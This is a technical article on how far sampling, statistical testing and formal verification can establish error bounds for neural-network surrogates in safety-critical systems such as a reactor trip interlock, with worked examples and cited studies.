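The assumed slope limit can also be wrong. In a water-cooled component, the wall temperature can jump when boiling covers the surface with a layer of steam. A limit derived from normal operation would then fail in the conditions the interlock is meant to handle.

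### A minimum number of samples for any algorithm

It might seem that a cleverer algorithm could reach the same guarantee with fewer samples. Berner and colleagues proved that none can avoid the steep growth in samples if the reference function may be any ReLU network of a given size. Let d be the number of inputs, L the number of layers, 3d the largest number of units in a layer, and c the largest size of any weight. If an algorithm recovers every such network to a worst-case error of ε from m samples, then

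m ≥ (Ω/32d)^d · ε^(−d), where Ω = c^L (3d)^(L−1) / 48

For ε = 1/1024 this simplifies to m ≥ 2^d c^(dL) (3d)^(d(L−2)). With two inputs, five layers and weights of at most 1, the minimum is 186,624 samples. With six inputs it is about 2.5 × 10²⁴, although a network of that size has only 1,171 parameters. Berner and colleagues' own example, with 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of up to 2, needs more samples than there are atoms in the universe.

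Part of the reason these numbers are so large is that the networks in the class can be extremely steep. The six-input network can have a slope of about 257,000 per unit, so an error of 1/1024 is a severe demand. A physical temperature model will normally be much flatter. The growth with the number of inputs, however, doesn't depend on the steepness, as the proof shows:

1. A ReLU network with at least three layers can produce a bump, a function that peaks at a chosen point and is exactly zero outside a small box around it. The limit on the weights also limits the slope, so a narrower bump has to be lower.
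2. Divide the domain into at least 2m equal boxes. The m samples can fall into at most m of them, so at least half the boxes are empty.
3. Compare three reference functions: zero everywhere, a bump of height b in one of the empty boxes, and the same bump upside down. All three are zero at every sample, so the algorithm returns the same function for each. At the peak, no single value can be closer than b to both b and −b, so for at least one of the bumps the error is b or more.
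4. The width of a box is proportional to m^(−1/d), and the greatest possible height of the bump is proportional to the width. The guaranteed error therefore can't fall faster than m^(−1/d).

Reducing the guaranteed error by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many samples when there are two inputs and a million times as many when there are six. The same steps work for any reference function when only a limit on its slope is known. In the trip example, the hidden bump is the 2.9 °C cone.

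An algorithm can still miss a bump even if it samples adaptively, using the values found so far to concentrate new points where the function seems to vary. If the function is zero everywhere, the algorithm samples some particular list of m points and gets zero at each one. If the function instead has a bump in a box that contains none of those points, the algorithm gets the same zeros, chooses the same points and misses the bump. Picking points at random doesn't help much either. Each random run leaves at least half the boxes empty, so there is some box that the runs miss at least half the time on average. Berner and colleagues also extend the proof to samples of a function's derivatives, which are used in physics-informed training. The extension works because a bump's derivatives are also zero outside its box.

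They also give an upper limit. For the same class of networks, the worst-case error of a table that returns the value at the nearest grid point falls at the same rate, m^(−1/d). More elaborate training can improve on the table by a constant factor, but it cannot improve the rate.

### How large the gap is in practice

Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x), a smooth function of one input. The network's average error was 2.8 × 10⁻³, but its worst-case error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large. At the trip example's scaling of 500 °C per unit, these errors are 1.4 °C and 95 °C. The function's steepness does not explain the worst-case error. Its slope never exceeds 34, so with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the nearest-sample table would be off by at most 0.017.

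They also ran 8,640 training experiments in which one network was trained to reproduce a second, randomly generated network from 100 to 100,000 samples. They measured the errors at nearly 17 million points. The largest errors were clearly greater than the average ones, and for networks with one input they seemed to level off as the number of samples grew. In one case with 100 samples, the average error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the largest was 2.7 × 10⁻³, because the target network had spikes between the samples. That factor of eleven is close to the factor of ten in Duvigneau's experiments, so the gap can be fairly mild for ordinary targets. But given the factor of 70, an engineer can't treat ten times the average error as a bound.

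### Reference functions that need fewer samples

Berner and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst target in a class, and they leave open whether typical targets are as hard. The theorem also covers only ReLU networks, and only when samples are the sole source of information. An engineer who knows the reference function doesn't have to reconstruct it and can compute it at any doubtful input. If the function is a formula, the engineer can also derive a limit on its slope or give the formula and the network together to a proof program.

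Functions in some classes are easy to recover from samples. Berner and colleagues give the example of a polynomial in one variable with m coefficients, which m exact samples determine. There can't be an undetected bump between the samples, because the only polynomial in the class that is zero at every sample point is the zero polynomial.

A limit on curvature is weaker than knowing that g is a polynomial, but it also helps a lot. Suppose the second derivative of the temperature model along each axis is at most 4,000 °C per unit squared. A table that interpolates linearly along each axis between grid points then has an error of at most 500s² °C per input, where s is the grid spacing. On the 100 × 100 grid this is 0.1 °C. The savings are greatest when there are many inputs:

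| Guarantee of 4 °C for | Assumption | Samples, two inputs | Samples, six inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the network | slopes of network and model | 20,449 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| a nearest-sample table | slope of model | 5,184 | 4 × 10¹² |
| an interpolating table | curvature of model | 289 | 6 × 10⁸ |

The last row doesn't apply to a ReLU network, because its sharp corners mean its curvature has no limit. A network with a smooth activation function has a curvature limit, but it must be computed. Even with that limit, six inputs require hundreds of millions of samples.

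Knowing that networks can approximate g very well is much less useful. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) considered functions for which the error of the best network shrinks arbitrarily fast as the network grows. Any algorithm that learns these functions from samples still needs on the order of ε^(−d) samples to guarantee a worst-case error of ε. They call this difference the theory-to-practice gap, since a small, accurate network exists but can't be identified from the samples. Their result applies only as ε approaches zero, and the 2022 theorem added explicit numbers.

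*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) sharpened the result for average errors. When the functions have many inputs, no algorithm using m samples can guarantee a root-mean-square error that falls much faster than 1/√m for every function in the class. At that rate, reducing the error from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁶ takes 10²⁴ times as many samples. The near-machine-precision results described earlier are consistent with this limit because they concern particular smooth targets, not the whole class.

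Grohs and colleagues also extended the gap to neural operators, which are networks that take a whole function as input, such as the heat flux along a wall. For these networks, the guaranteed worst-case error doesn't fall as any power of m, however small the power. This matters for surrogates of plasma or fluid models that take profiles as inputs, unless their designers can add knowledge about which profiles occur.

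### Networks that fit every sample and still predict well

Large networks seem to contradict this. They often have far more parameters than samples and fit the training data exactly, yet still predict new data well, where traditional statistics would lead us to expect severe overfitting.

"Predict well" here means predicting well on average. DeVore and colleagues explain that machine learning researchers judge a network on new inputs drawn at random, usually from the same distribution as the training data. A narrow error hardly affects this average. The 100 °C cone in the trip example covers 0.016% of the unit square. If the network is exact everywhere else, its average error is 0.005 °C, and only about one random test input in 6,200 falls on the cone. For the same reason, the bump argument is much weaker for average errors. Berner and colleagues note that the number of samples needed to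 reach a given root-mean-square error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

DeVore and colleagues explain part of the good average performance with a simpler model, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed functions with more weights than samples. Some combinations of the weights can change without affecting the output at any sample. The loss doesn't depend on these combinations, so gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves them at their starting values. If those values are small, the fitted curve has no large swings beyond those needed to fit the samples. Very wide networks behave roughly the same way.

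This works well if the reference function g is also free of large swings, so it amounts to an unstated assumption about g. It does not help if g has a narrow feature that the samples missed, and it does not bound the error. DeVore and colleagues derive a bound for least-squares fitting that multiplies the best achievable error by a factor, but the factor is infinite once there are at least as many parameters as samples.

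*An analysis of training and generalization errors in shallow and deep networks* (Mhaskar and Poggio, 2018) is unusual in studying generalization through the largest error instead of the average. It starts from a classical result about approximating periodic functions of one variable with sums of sine and cosine waves, which it relates to neural networks. For N evenly spaced samples, there is always a sum with about 3N coefficients that matches every sample and whose worst-case error is at most three times the smallest possible for waves of those frequencies. This can fail with only N coefficients, so extra parameters can help reduce worst-case error.

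But the result guarantees only that each function has a good interpolating curve. The sine wave from the previous section and the zero function are both zero at every sample, but the good curve for the sine wave is the wave itself, and the good curve for the zero function is zero. Someone who has only the samples cannot tell which of the two to use.

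## What testing on random inputs can establish

The sample counts in the previous section are so large because the guarantee has to cover every input. A guarantee that covers all but a small fraction of inputs takes far fewer samples, and the number doesn't depend on the network's input dimension or how steep the reference function is.

### What a held-out test measures

Engineers usually set some samples aside before training and measure the network's error on them afterwards. To make this held-out set a pass-or-fail test, they choose a tolerance, such as the 4 °C in the trip example's error budget, and count an input as a failure if the network's error on it exceeds that tolerance. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn input is a failure. The fraction of failures in the test estimates p if three conditions hold.

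First, the draws must be independent. A plant that logs its sensors every millisecond records 3.6 million readings an hour, but if the plant stays at one operating point for that hour, the readings provide little more evidence than a single test. Lye and colleagues suggest choosing training samples from low-discrepancy sequences, which cover the domain more evenly than random points do. These points are not independent either, so the formulas below don't apply to them.

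Second, the test inputs must be drawn from the distribution the network will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Plant logs come almost entirely from normal operation, so a test set drawn from them may contain no input near 600 °C. Littlewood and Strigini consider the probability of failure on demand a suitable measure for a safety system that acts only when something else has gone wrong. In the trip example, the test inputs would then come from episodes in which the component overheats. Real episodes are rare, so somebody has to simulate them and decide how likely each kind is.

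Third, nobody may have used the test inputs to train, adjust or select the network.

### The zero-failure rule

If each input fails with probability p, then n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose a network passes all n tests, and the engineers want to claim that p is below some value p₀. If p were p₀ or more, the chance of this result would be at most (1 − p₀)^n. They can make the claim with confidence 1 − δ if

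(1 − p₀)^n ≤ δ

For small p₀, this means that n must be at least about ln(1/δ)/p₀. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln 20 ≈ 3, so n ≈ 3/p₀. Showing that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ therefore requires about 30,000 tests with no failures, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ requires about three billion. Raising the confidence to 99% requires about 50% more tests. If one test fails, the number needed for 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence rises from 30,000 to about 47,000.

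95% confidence means that a network with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a particular network that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure probability below 10⁻⁴. Suppose engineers train 20 networks, each with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁴, and test each on its own 30,000 inputs. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they install a network because it passed, they can't claim 95% confidence in it. The safe practice is to choose the network first and then test it once on fresh inputs.

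In the trip example, suppose the network is wrong by 50 °C on one millionth of the domain. The chance that 30,000 uniformly drawn tests all miss this region is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^30,000 ≈ 0.97. The engineers will probably see no failures and conclude that p is below 10⁻⁴. That conclusion is true, but it does not bound the worst-case error. The engineers would need three million tests to have a 95% chance of finding the region.

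With six inputs, one millionth of the domain can also be a box that spans a tenth of each input's range, since 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. If the plant's full-power operating point lies in that box, the plant may spend months there, and the failure probability in use is then close to 1.

A slope limit makes random tests more informative. If the network and the model each change by at most 400 °C per unit, as in the previous section, the error changes by at most 800 °C per unit. Around an input with a 50 °C error, the error stays above 4 °C out to a distance of 46/800 = 0.0575. With two inputs, that neighbourhood covers at least 0.26% of the domain even if the worst point is in a corner, so a 50 °C error cannot be confined to one millionth of the domain, and 1,150 random tests have a 95% chance of hitting the neighbourhood. With six inputs, the error can be confined to one millionth of the domain, because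 a ball of that radius fills only 0.19 millionths of it. If the worst point is in a corner, only 1/64 of the ball lies inside the domain, and a 95% chance of hitting that part takes about a billion tests.

### Validating networks that imitate predictive controllers

Large tests seldom finish with no failures at all. Hoeffding's inequality covers the general case. If a fraction μ̃ of n independent tests pass and the true pass probability is μ, then

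P(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/2n). With confidence 1 − δ, the true pass probability is at least μ̃ − ε.

*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) uses tests on random inputs to validate a network that imitates a model predictive controller for a simulated chemical reactor. The original controller took 0.71 seconds on average to compute a command, and the network took 3 milliseconds. Each command is a coolant flow between 0 and 2, and the original controller is designed to keep the reactor stable and within its limits even if every command is off by up to 0.0051. The same guarantee holds for the network as long as its commands stay within 0.0051 of the original controller's.

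To test whether it does, they drew starting states uniformly from all those the controller can handle. From each one, they simulated the reactor under the network's control until it came close to its target state. A run passed if the network's command was within 0.0051 of the original controller's at every step. They counted each whole run as one test because successive states within a run depend on each other, whereas the starting states are independent.

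Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed. At 99% confidence, ε is 0.0087, so the network stays within the tolerance from at least 99% of starting states. The roughly 45 failed runs may not have destabilised the reactor, since it can tolerate some command errors larger than 0.0051. But the result does not bound the error in those runs, and the figure of 99% of starting states applies only when they are drawn uniformly. A plant that mostly starts from one corner of the domain could stay within the tolerance much less often.

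Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when failures are rare, because ε is the same however few there are. To show a pass probability of 99% at 99% confidence, it needs about 26,500 runs even if every one passes, while the zero-failure rule needs 459. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, replace it with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance σ̂² of the results:

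ε = √(2σ̂² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

When nearly all runs pass, σ̂² is close to zero and the first term almost vanishes. For Hertneck and colleagues' results, ε would fall from 0.0087 to 0.001, which would raise the guaranteed share of starting states from 99.0% to about 99.8%.

Yu and colleagues also make the test harder to pass by luck. In the 2018 procedure, if a network fails, the engineers add more runs and check again, and if it still fails, they retrain it and start over. Every check is another chance for a bad network to pass by luck, and the stated 99% confidence doesn't account for this. In the newer procedure, a network that passes must pass again on a second, independent sample or be retrained. Retraining still adds chances, so ten attempts could raise the risk of accepting a bad network to as much as ten times δ. In Yu and colleagues' example, an unstable system with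 two state variables, the tolerated error is only 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ in a command between −2 and 2, and they computed six million training and test samples to meet that tolerance.

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the same kind with over 35,000 runs. In 97.99% of them, the network's error stayed below 2% throughout. A review, *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), describes a more complex controller whose developers had difficulty passing the Hoeffding test at high probability levels, although the network worked well in practice.

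### Error intervals from conformal prediction

The tests so far start from a fixed tolerance and measure how often the network exceeds it. Conformal prediction works the other way round. The engineer chooses how often the error may exceed the limit, and the method finds the limit:

1. Draw n calibration inputs that played no part in training, and compute the absolute error at each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
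3. To cover a fraction 1 − α of new inputs, take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Report every later estimate as N(x) ± q.

With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 99%, q is the 990th smallest error. If q is 3 °C, a network output of 570 °C becomes 570 ± 3 °C. The method works because the error on a new input from the same distribution is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. This requires no assumption about the network or how its errors are distributed. A target of 99.99% needs at least 9,999 calibration inputs, and with exactly 9,999, q is the largest error.

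The 99% is an average over inputs. If the component is overheating in 1% of inputs, the interval can be wrong for all of them and still have 99% coverage, even though overheating is when the interlock is needed. The 99% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration inputs, the true coverage of a particular q typically differs from 99% by about 0.3 percentage points.

Engineers can calibrate separately on overheating inputs, which gives 99% coverage within that group if they have enough such inputs. They can also widen the interval where they expect the network to be less accurate. Neither step guarantees coverage at every input, because q would stay the same if all the calibration inputs missed a narrow bump.

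### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Some safety requirements are far stricter than 10⁻⁴. For civil aircraft, a common one is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from each critical system over 30 years. Nuclear protection systems can have similar targets. The retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that the proposed British version of the EPR reactor required a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻⁹. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this would take three billion simulated demands without a failure.

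Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such tests would take. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy in real time would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

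They also examined two ways around this. One is to find and fix faults and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program they studied, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. This objection is stronger for networks, because retraining to correct one error can change the output for any input.

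The other way is to run several versions and let them vote. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, independently of each other, two will fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being difficult for everyone. Networks trained on the same samples share an even more direct cause of failure, since none of them was trained on what lies between the samples.

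Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, if a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t + t₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%.

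### Simulation at scale

Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini accept in their retrospective that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. They also reject the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, that others have attributed to them. They argue that what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

For a learned function, the bottleneck is usually the time it takes to compute the reference values:

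| Time per reference value | 30,000 tests | Three billion tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond (a fast physical model) | 30 seconds | 35 days |
| 0.71 seconds (Hertneck and colleagues' controller) | 6 hours | 67 years |
| 7 hours (Lye and colleagues' air-flow simulation) | 24 years | 2.4 million years |

These times are for one machine, and a thousand machines would cut them by a factor of a thousand. So an engineer with a fast model can run billions of tests.

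Butler and Finelli identified an exception that suits interlocks. A system that rarely has to act needs fewer tests, because the number of tests depends on how many inputs it must handle correctly during its mission. They calculate that the target that takes a million years to test at ten inputs a second would take an expected 16 days if the system received one input a month and each test took 0.1 seconds. They set this case aside because such slow systems are not usually real-time systems. An interlock may well face only one real demand a month, but each test would have to simulate a whole overheating episode, and the calculation doesn't cover false trips.

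Littlewood and Strigini argue that once engineers can run enough tests, the main doubts concern the test harness, which generates the inputs and runs the tests, and the oracle, which decides whether each answer is right. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a mistake in the harness hides failures, engineers can't be more than about 99.9% sure of a claim that rests only on the tests, even after a trillion passes. Simulation also can't detect an error of more than 3 °C in the physical model, or a shift in a sensor's scale like the one at the São Paulo reactor.

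### Searching for the worst error

Engineers can search for the input with the largest error instead of drawing inputs at random. A simple search starts at a random input, computes the direction in which |N(x) − g(x)| increases fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats until the error stops growing. It then restarts from another random input. If they can't compute the reference model's gradient, engineers can use an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the inputs with the largest errors and tries random variations on them.

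This search can be far more efficient than random testing. Suppose the 50 °C error occupies a millionth of the domain, but the error rises gradually towards it across the surrounding 1%. The search can reach the 50 °C error from any starting point in that 1%, so 300 random starts give it a 95% chance of success. At 50 steps each, that takes 15,000 evaluations, whereas random testing needs three million for the same chance. If the error is a spike with no slope around it, like the bumps in the previous section, the search is no better than random testing.

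A search gives a lower limit on the worst-case error. If it finds an input with an error of 12 °C, the 4 °C bound is wrong. If it finds nothing above 3 °C, the engineers have some reason for optimism, but they can't convert this into a failure probability, because the search didn't draw its inputs at random from those the plant will meet. Littlewood and Strigini took a similar view of "stress testing" in 1993, calling it an aid to debugging more than a way to measure dependability, partly because software can behave completely differently on neighbouring inputs. That applies less to a network with a known slope limit, which engineers can use to check a grid of inputs and prove a bound between its points.

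### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. The Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand. The observer must be almost fully convinced that the system meets the requirement before the test begins.

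A good record with earlier products rarely justifies such a belief. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the new product still has an 8% chance of missing its target. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects. Expert analysis also warrants caution. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) remarks that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are sufficiently improbable are often wrong.

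Proofs provide a different kind of prior evidence. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that they bear on the probability that a system has no faults at all, whereas a test bounds how often it fails. A network would have no faults if its error stayed within tolerance at every input in the domain. If engineers are 99% sure that a proof of this is sound and applies to the installed network, they can be at least 99% sure that the approximation error will never cause a missed trip, however many demands the interlock faces. No feasible number of random tests supports such a claim unless the engineers also know something about the function between the test points.

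## Proving an error bound over the whole operating domain

Testing uses only a network's outputs, but an engineer who has the network can also use its weights to calculate limits on its outputs throughout a region, including at inputs nobody has tried. If the reference function is a formula or a table, the engineer can do the same for it, and a program can then prove a bound on the difference between the network and the reference. A sound verifier is a program that reports a property as proved only if the property is true. It may still fail to prove some true properties, which causes most of the difficulty in practice.

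### The cell method for fuel gauges

Aircraft fuel gauges have traditionally used look-up tables to convert readings into a quantity of fuel, and these tables become cumbersome as the number of inputs grows. Zakrzewski, in *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent filed in 1999, proposed replacing such a table with a network. He argued that training may be unpredictable but a trained network is a fixed function, so certifying it should be no harder than certifying the table. His method works like this:

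1. Lay a grid over the operating domain, which divides it into rectangular cells.
2. At every corner of every cell, compute the network, the table and the gradient of each (the list of slopes along each input). Subtract to get the error and the error's gradient.
3. From the network's weights, compute a limit on how fast its gradient can change. Compute the same limit for the table within each cell.
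4. Use these numbers to bound the error everywhere in the cell.
5. Take the largest bound over all the cells. If it is too large, use a finer grid and repeat.

Step 4 relies on Taylor's theorem. Let e(x) = N(x) − g(x) be the error, c the corner nearest to x, and r the distance between them. If the gradient of e changes by at most K per unit of distance, then

|e(x)| ≤ |e(c)| + ‖∇e(c)‖r + ½Kr²

The patent averages over all the corners of a cell instead of using the nearest corner, but its bound has the same three terms. *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) describes the procedure for networks that replace large multi-input tables.

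In the trip example, the slope limits alone gave a bound of 5.7 °C on the 100 × 100 grid. Gradients at the corners can show that the network and the model rise and fall together, which tightens the bound. Suppose that at the corners of one cell the error is close to zero, its gradient is 20 °C per unit, and K is 5,000 °C per unit squared. No point in the cell is more than 0.00714 from a corner, so the error is at most

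20 × 0.00714 + ½ × 5,000 × 0.00714² ≈ 0.14 + 0.13 = 0.27 °C

If the same figures held at every corner, a much coarser grid would be enough to prove the 4 °C bound in the error budget. Two inputs would need 441 points instead of 20,449, and six inputs would need 1.8 billion instead of 2 × 10¹⁴. At a millisecond each, 1.8 billion model evaluations would take three weeks, plus the time to compute gradients.

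K must hold throughout each cell, so it can't be estimated from the corners alone. Zakrzewski derives the network's share of K from the size of its weights and the steepest curvature of its S-shaped units. Calculating this share separately for each cell gives a tighter limit, he notes, because most units can't reach their steepest point within a small cell. The table's share comes from its stored entries, because a fixed rule interpolates between them. If the reference were a simulator, engineers would have to derive its share from the physics.

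Zakrzewski also covers the harder case of a network that estimates fuel mass from noisy pressure, temperature, acceleration and ultrasonic readings. His grid covers the states of the tank, such as its two tilt angles and the height of the fuel, rather than the readings. A model converts each state into the readings it would produce, so the method skips combinations of readings that cannot occur. Noise adds at most the network's Lipschitz constant times the size of the noise to the error. The bound still depends on the tank model, and Zakrzewski warns that if this model is inaccurate, the network will be too.

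The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so Zakrzewski (2004) concluded that the method suits only problems with few inputs. *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* stud
ies random sampling as an alternative, which bounds how often the error is large but not how large it can be.

### Interval bounds

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) credits Zakrzewski with the first method its authors know of for verifying simple networks with one hidden layer. Later methods made progress on larger networks by using the structure of ReLU units. These units have sharp corners, so K doesn't exist for them and the Taylor bound fails. Modern verifiers instead follow a whole region of inputs through the network, layer by layer.

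A network with a single ReLU unit can fit every training sample exactly and still be wrong between them. Let N(x) = 0.5x + ReLU(x − 0.5), and let the reference function be x² for x from 0 to 1. The two agree exactly at 0, 0.5 and 1, so the training loss on those three samples would be zero. Between those points, the network's output is too high, with a maximum error of 0.0625 at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75.

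Interval bound propagation computes a lowest and highest possible value for every quantity in the calculation:

1. The input x lies in [0, 1], so 0.5x lies in [0, 0.5].
2. x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the ReLU's output lies in [0, 0.5].
3. The network's output is the sum, so it lies in [0, 1].
4. x² also lies in [0, 1], so the difference lies in [−1, 1].

This proves that the error never exceeds 1, which is a valid bound but sixteen times the actual maximum error. The bound is loose because the calculation allows N(x) and x² to come from different inputs. The difference would be 1 only if the network received x = 1 while the reference received x = 0.

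Splitting the domain tightens the bound because two inputs in the same small piece can't differ by much. The bound falls to 0.75 with two equal pieces and to about 0.44 with four. When n is a multiple of four, n equal pieces give a bound of 0.0625 + 1.5/n, so with 200 pieces we can prove the error is at most 0.07.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each quantity depends on x. Instead of two numbers, it encloses each quantity between two straight lines. On [0, 1], the function ReLU(x − 0.5) lies below the line 0.5x, which joins its values at the two ends. It lies above the line α(x − 0.5) for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, adding the network's other term gives

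x − 0.25 ≤ N(x) ≤ x

The reference function, x², has the same bounds. It lies below the line x, which joins its end points, and above x − 0.25, which touches it at x = 0.5. Since both functions lie between x − 0.25 and x, the error is at most 0.25. With a slope of α = 0, the bound would have been 0.5. The verifier α,β-CROWN, named partly after these slopes, adjusts them by gradient ascent to tighten the bound, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

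Splitting the domain at x = 0.5 now gives the exact error range. On the left half, the ReLU is always zero, so N(x) = 0.5x. Since x² lies between 0.5x − 0.0625 and 0.5x there, the error is between 0 and 0.0625. On the right half, the ReLU is always active, so N(x) = 1.5x − 0.5, and the same argument gives the same range.

| Method | Pieces | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| Slope limits from three exact samples | – | 0.875 |
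| Intervals | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals | 4 | 0.44 |
| Intervals | 200 | 0.07 |
| Linear bounds | 1 | 0.25 |
| Linear bounds | 2 | 0.0625 (exact) |

Linear bounds take more computation than intervals. For L layers of n units, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* gives a complexity on the order of Ln² for interval analysis and L²n³ for DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds. For six layers of 50 units, the second figure is 300 times the first. The extra precision is usually worth the added computation, because loose intervals grow looser with every layer and can only be tightened by more splitting.

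Verifiers automate the splitting with branch and bound. They compute a bound for the whole region, and if it is too loose to prove the property, they cut the region in two and try each part again, dropping the parts where the proof succeeds. Cutting the input range works well when a network has few inputs, but when it has many, verifiers usually pick a ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative and treat the two cases separately. With k such units there may be 2^k cases. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case, although good bounds often eliminate nearly all the cases early.

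### Exact encodings

An engineer can also hand the whole question to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming finds the maximum of a function subject to linear constraints, where some variables may take only whole values. It can represent a ReLU exactly with one variable z that is either 0 or 1. In the example, let t = x − 0.5 be the unit's input, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and let y be its output. The constraints are

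y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ 0.5z, y ≤ t + 0.5(1 − z)

If z = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If z = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal t. The solver maximises 0.5x + y − x² and returns 0.0625, together with an input where this error occurs. The x² term makes the problem quadratic, which many of these solvers can also handle. If the engineer stops the solver early, it still gives a valid upper bound on the error, though not the tightest one.

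The constant 0.5 in the last two constraints is a limit on |t|, and programs usually obtain such limits by interval propagation. If the limits are too loose, the solver must examine many more cases, so *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) tightens them first. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) removes parts of the network before encoding it. Its example is a two-input network that models a whole chemical plant that makes hydrogen-rich gas. The savings are greatest for deep networks, where loose limits compound from layer to layer.

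Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers look for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To prove a bound, an engineer has the solver look for a counterexample, an input x with |N(x) − g(x)| > ε. With ε = 0.07, the solver reports that none exists, which proves the bound, but with ε = 0.05 it returns one, such as x = 0.25. Counterexamples are useful because anyone can check one by running the network.

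Exact here refers to exact arithmetic. Most verifiers analyse an idealised network without rounding, and the next section describes cases where rounding misleads them.

### Encoding the reference function

Most verification research concerns classifiers and usually involves checking whether a small change to an image can change its label, which requires no reference function. To prove that |N(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε, the verifier needs the reference function g in a form that it can bound along with N. How easy this is depends on the kind of function.

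If g is linear, the engineer can add a connection that carries the inputs directly to the output and subtract g there. This produces one slightly larger network whose output is the error. The LinearizeNN benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. In each region, the verifier must show that the original network's output stays within a margin of a linear model.

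If g contains squares, sines or products, the engineer can build those operations into the extra part of the network, but the verifier must be able to enclose them between lines, as in the x² example. The same report describes an electricity grid benchmark in which one part of the network predicts a grid's operating point and a second part uses sines, cosines and squares to compute how badly the prediction violates the grid's physical limits. The benchmark's designers put the formulas inside the network because the competition's language for stating properties had no trigonometric functions. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version of the language, released in 2026, allows nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks.

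If g is a look-up table, the engineer can treat each cell separately. The entries at a cell's corners bound the table's output within that cell, and the verifier checks that the network's output is no more than ε outside those bounds.

A simulator is much harder to encode because it may run thousands of lines of code for each value. The physical temperature can't be encoded at all. In the trip example, a verifier can bound the difference between the network and the physical model, but the 3 °C for the model's own error has to come from measurements.

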